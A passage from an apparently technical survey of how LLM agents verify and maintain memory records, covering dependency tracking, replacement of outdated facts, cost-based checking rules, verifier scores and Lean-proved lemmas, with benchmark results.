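Of the 391 records with a settled label, 78 (20 percent) were unsupported. If the program had saved only the records that passed the check in the last column, the unsupported share of its store would have fallen to 13.5 percent with Gemma and 18.5 percent with Llama. This is a small improvement, and it requires an extra model call on every record.

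The models seem to accept a false combination because its parts look plausible. When Liu and Zhao replaced the plausible passages with irrelevant ones, acceptance of invalid records fell from 65–88 percent to 0–10 percent. However, more detailed checking made two of the models reject many more supported records. When the models were asked to confirm four additional true details about these records, acceptance fell from 93.3 to 2.6 percent for Gemma and from 97.4 to 35.5 percent for Llama, but hardly changed for Qwen.

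Being stricter can also do harm, because it can leave out records the agent needs. On questions that needed a particular record, removing it raised the failure rate by 93 to 99 points, while distorting it raised the rate by 84 to 93 points. These tests used conversations. Agents that work with tools have an easier option, because the program can store a command's output beside the conclusion, so nobody has to reconstruct the evidence later.

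### When a premise changes later

Even a well-supported record needs a link to whatever could undermine it. The agent can make that link most easily when it reaches the conclusion, because it can see then what the conclusion depends on. On Monday, the agent could see which archive format its tests used, but the colleague who changed the format on Wednesday may not have known that a release decision depended on it.

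Each time the model verifies a result, Tether, the system from *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, has it store the result with the exact versions of everything the result depends on. Before the agent reads its memory, the program follows these links through the whole store. If anything along the chain has failed, or the store contains a mention of a newer version of it, the program shows the result as unsettled. The agent then usually rechecks the result. Truth-maintenance systems work on the same principle, but Tether uses a language model to extract the dependencies from ordinary messages.

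In one test history, a user pastes a build log that shows a library using a model signed with a certain key. The library, model and key all pass verification. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions a security notice revoking the key, and six sessions after that asks the agent to publish the library. The main test had 60 artificial worlds of this kind, with 2,903 decisions to publish an item or hold it back. GPT-6 Luna, with reasoning switched off, both wrote the memory and made the decisions. The middle column of the table covers items that failed because of something they depended on.

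| Memory | Failing items published | Checks per item |
|---|---|---|
| None; the agent checks everything | 0% | 1.00 |
| Separate facts, no dependencies | 61.9% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42.2% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| Every old result discarded after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

Tether needed 37 percent fewer checks than an agent that checked everything. It saves the most checks when a change affects few items, because the agent still rechecks nearly all the affected ones.

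In many cases, the agent with separate facts could hardly have done better, because its context contained nothing about the failure and looked the same as if nothing had failed. It published 645 of the 657 failing items that it decided on from memory alone in this situation. But when the failure did appear in its context, it still published 199 of 318. Showing it the entire store, both when it wrote records and when it read them, left the overall rate at 25 percent.

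The agent's reliability depends heavily on recording the links. In a variation of the test, the build log sometimes arrived in a different session from the verification. Tether published 9.4 percent of the failing items when the log came one session earlier and 22.1 percent when it came two sessions later. The agent published 1 of 370 failing items when every link in the chain was present, and 40 of 81 when at least one was missing. If a model misses each link with probability $q$, a chain of $d$ links is incomplete with probability $1-(1-q)^d$. A model that misses 10 percent of links would therefore leave 27 percent of three-link chains incomplete.

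Weaker models recorded less. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Tether still published 30 percent of the items with failed dependencies. The model was also tested on 24 real security notices about software libraries. When the user mentioned a notice only in passing, the model usually failed to record which versions it affected, and the agent published in about two thirds of these cases. Wang, Wu and colleagues recommend checking everything if one bad release would do serious harm and the recorded dependencies may be incomplete.

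### When new facts replace old ones

Sometimes a new fact directly replaces an old one, so the program doesn't have to follow a chain. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) gives each record a key for its subject and a value for its content, such as "archive format" and "zip". New evidence with the same key either supports the record or conflicts with it. The program estimates the record's reliability with the formula that MSCE uses for its skills, counting conflicts as failures. It archives the record if the estimate falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. This rule alone would be slow, since a record with 20 successes would need 49 conflicts before being archived. TEPA therefore also archives a record when its recent success rate drops below 0.34, which can happen after as few as three recent results.

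In the main test, the tool that worked for certain tasks changed without notice. After the change, the agent succeeded on 21.0 percent of tasks with a memory that kept every record, 30.9 percent with no memory, and 95.0 percent with TEPA. It also succeeded on 21.0 percent with a memory that replaced an old record only after a new success, because the old tool stayed in memory until another one had worked. The results were almost the same when the tasks involved reading real files.

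Zhou and colleagues also give a condition under which outdated memory is worse than none. Let $\xi$ be the chance that the program retrieves an outdated record, $\eta$ the chance that the agent follows it, and $b$ the benefit of the records that are still correct. Memory does harm overall when

$$\xi\eta > b.$$

The tool tests used a fixed program in place of a language model, so they don't show how often a model would follow an outdated record. A model might notice the failures and try something else. A separate test of updated facts did use a language model to answer the questions. TEPA scored 89.0 percent on it, the same as keeping only the latest value for each key, while a memory that kept everything scored 58.3 percent. TEPA's score fell to 4.0 percent when questions combined several facts.

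In the release example, TEPA would replace zip with tar but leave "the archive tests pass" in use, since that record has a different key. Tether's links cover this case. With either system, the program should keep the old record as history, as *PACMI* (2026) recommends, because a developer may later ask why Monday's release looked safe.

### When is a check worth its cost?

A record that may be out of date isn't always worth checking. Most checks turn out to be unnecessary, as Anand found for tests after code changes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* that whether to check should depend on the action as well as the memory. In their example, an agent with a sixty-day-old shipping address could reasonably send printed documents there without asking, but should confirm the address before sending something valuable.

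Suppose the address is wrong with probability $p$ and a wrong shipment costs $\theta$. The agent can also decline to ship, at a cost of $\kappa$. If it doesn't check, its best expected cost is the smaller of $p\theta$ and $\kappa$. If it pays $c$ for a check, its expected cost becomes

$$c + \Pr(\text{confirm})\min(p^{+}\theta,\kappa) + \Pr(\text{refute})\min(p^{-}\theta,\kappa),$$

where $p^{+}$ and $p^{-}$ are the chances that the address is wrong after the check confirms or refutes it. The agent should check when this second cost is lower. The table uses made-up numbers. The address is wrong 10 percent of the time, the check is right 95 percent of the time and costs 1, and declining costs 10.

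| Cost of a wrong shipment | Ship now | Decline now | Check first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 10 | 1.5 | Ship |
| 500 | 50 | 10 | 4.9 | Check |
| 5,000 | 500 | 10 | 11 | Decline |

A check is worth running only if its result could change what the agent does. With the cheap shipment, the agent would ship even after a bad result. With the most expensive one, it would decline to ship even after a good result, because a 95 percent reliable check leaves too much risk. A perfect check would lower the expected cost in this third case to 2, making it the best choice.

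Their system, AMV-Guard, identifies the premises of a proposed action, estimates how likely each is to be wrong, and applies a version of this rule after every check. It can't use the model's stated confidence directly, because in their tests that confidence differed from the real error rate by an average of 32 percentage points. Correction with training data reduced the difference to 8 points.

On ToolSandbox, a set of simulated tasks with tools, AMV-Guard used 33.9 percent fewer resources on checks than a policy that did not adapt to earlier results. No harmful actions got through under either policy. On AppWorld, AMV-Guard used 21.3 percent fewer resources, but 7.9 percent of cases still led to harmful actions. The agent completed 28.0 percent of AppWorld tasks with AMV-Guard, 30.5 percent with the non-adaptive policy, and 35.5 percent when it never checked.

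To use the rule, someone must also estimate how bad each kind of mistake would be, and the rule can't protect the agent from a false premise that the system failed to identify. The choice is easy for the glob release, because rerunning the archive tests takes one command and a broken release could affect every user.

### Keeping the result with the record

Once the agent has paid for a check, the program should keep the result. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *MemGuard*, store four values with every lesson $m$:

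$$d_m = (R_m, c_m, \ell_m, \nu_m).$$

Each lesson has a score for the attempt behind it, the verifier's confidence, a label (success, failure or uncertain) and the time of the check. The verifier is a language model that looks at the trajectory, test output and error messages, but never at the benchmark's answers. A lesson enters normal use only if its score is at least 0.70 and its confidence at least 0.60. Other lessons remain provisional, become warnings or are dropped. The program later uses the same values to rank lessons, settle conflicts and choose what to archive.

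MemGuard did better than ReasoningBank with all four models on all four benchmarks. The table shows averages over the models. "Filter only" means the verifier chose which lessons to save, but the program didn't use the verifier's scores afterwards.

| Benchmark | No memory | ReasoningBank | Filter only | MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 58.3% | 62.4% | 62.8% | 65.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 74.0% | 77.8% | 78.7% | 80.7% |
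| WebArena | 43.2% | 49.4% | 53.0% | 55.6% |
| Mind2Web (steps) | 39.7% | 43.3% | 44.7% | 48.0% |

Filtering alone produced more than half of MemGuard's improvement over ReasoningBank on WebArena, but almost none of it on the terminal tasks. MemGuard also merges and archives lessons, so stored scores may not account for all of the remaining gain.

The verifier agreed with human inspection in 83 to 86 percent of 800 cases. It accepted as successes 9.3 percent of the attempts that had failed according to the benchmarks' own results. Its score describes an attempt at one moment and doesn't list what the result depends on. After Wednesday's change, the record of the archive tests could therefore keep its high score until a conflict or a failure showed that it was out of date. A program should store both verifier results and dependencies.

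### How much a checker helps a long chain

An agent that gets 99 percent of its steps right, with independent errors, completes about 61 percent of 50-step tasks. If a checker catches 80 percent of the errors and the agent repairs them before moving on, the error rate per step falls from 1 percent to 0.2 percent, and the chance of completing 50 steps rises to $0.998^{50}$, or about 90 percent.

This assumes that the checker never does harm, but false alarms can lead the agent to spoil correct steps. The table applies the earlier revised-answer formula to individual steps, so it counts both repaired errors and spoiled correct steps.

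| Checker | Accuracy per step | Success over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.990 | 61% |
| Repairs 80% of errors | 0.998 | 90% |
| Two such checkers with independent misses | 0.9996 | 98% |
| Repairs 80%, but cannot detect half of all errors | 0.994 | 74% |
| Two checkers with that same blind spot | 0.9948 | 77% |
| Repairs 80%, but spoils 0.5% of correct steps | 0.993 | 71% |

A checker that is the same model as the agent, or a closely related one, is likely to miss some of the same errors. Adding a second copy of the model therefore helps very little, while a real test run could expose an error that both copies miss. For this reason, *M2F* (2026), a system that translates mathematics textbooks into formal language, doesn't treat approval by reviewer models as a guarantee.

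False alarms can easily outnumber errors. The agent makes half an error on average in a 50-step task. Judging from MemGuard's published figures, its verifier rejected roughly 15 percent of successful attempts. A step checker with that rate would raise about seven false alarms per task. If the agent responds by rerunning a test, it only loses time. If it rewrites the step, it may break something, as models often did when they reviewed their own correct answers. Spoiling one correct step in 124 would cancel the benefit of repairing 80 percent of the errors.

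### Agents that store proved lemmas

A mathematical proof can give an agent a much stronger kind of record. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), from ByteDance, describes an agent that writes proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean's kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules.

The agent starts from a formal statement. One model writes a proof in ordinary language, and another turns it into an outline of lemmas, smaller results that still need proofs. The agent then tries to prove or disprove each lemma. When Lean accepts a lemma's proof, the program saves the lemma, and the agent can use it later without proving it again. If the agent can't prove a lemma, the system breaks it into smaller ones, and if the agent disproves it, the system revises the outline. By December 2025, the system had solved 88 percent of the 660 university competition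 problems in PutnamBench and 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition.

Unlike the release decision, a saved lemma states the conditions it needs, and no later event can change whether its conclusion follows from them. The agent can therefore build a long argument on saved lemmas without the steady loss of reliability shown in the table above. A new version of Lean's mathematical library might still cause problems by changing a definition that a proof uses, but Seed-Prover searches one fixed version.

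The program must keep proved and unproved lemmas apart. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) describes a shared pool that records, for each proposed lemma, whether Lean has accepted it and which lemmas it should depend on. The agent's instructions include a warning that unproved entries may be wrong. *CircuitProver* (2026), which verifies computer hardware designs, keeps one library of theorems that Lean has checked and another of written advice about how to use them. Bad advice can waste the agent's time, but it can't make Lean accept an invalid proof.

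**Lean does not check whether the formal statement is the one people meant.** *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) warns that a valid proof may establish something other than the intended claim. For example, Lean's subtraction for natural numbers gives 0 for 2 − 5, so a statement about differences can mean something its author didn't expect. The ByteDance team removed several of Paul Erdős's problems from its tests because their formal versions contained errors. It also found significant errors of this kind in another benchmark, CombiBench.

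*A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) points out that a proof also depends on the definitions, imported results and axioms it uses. People still have to judge whether these express the intended mathematics. In *M2F*, people compared every theorem used as a proof target with the textbook it came from and found nothing to correct. *ProofVMM* (2026) lists further checks from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, including comparing the theorem with a trusted version of the statement and running the proof through an independent kernel.

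An agent can't prove most of what it remembers. It might prove that a function returns every matching file under stated assumptions, but to find out whether the archive format is still zip, it has to look at the configuration file.
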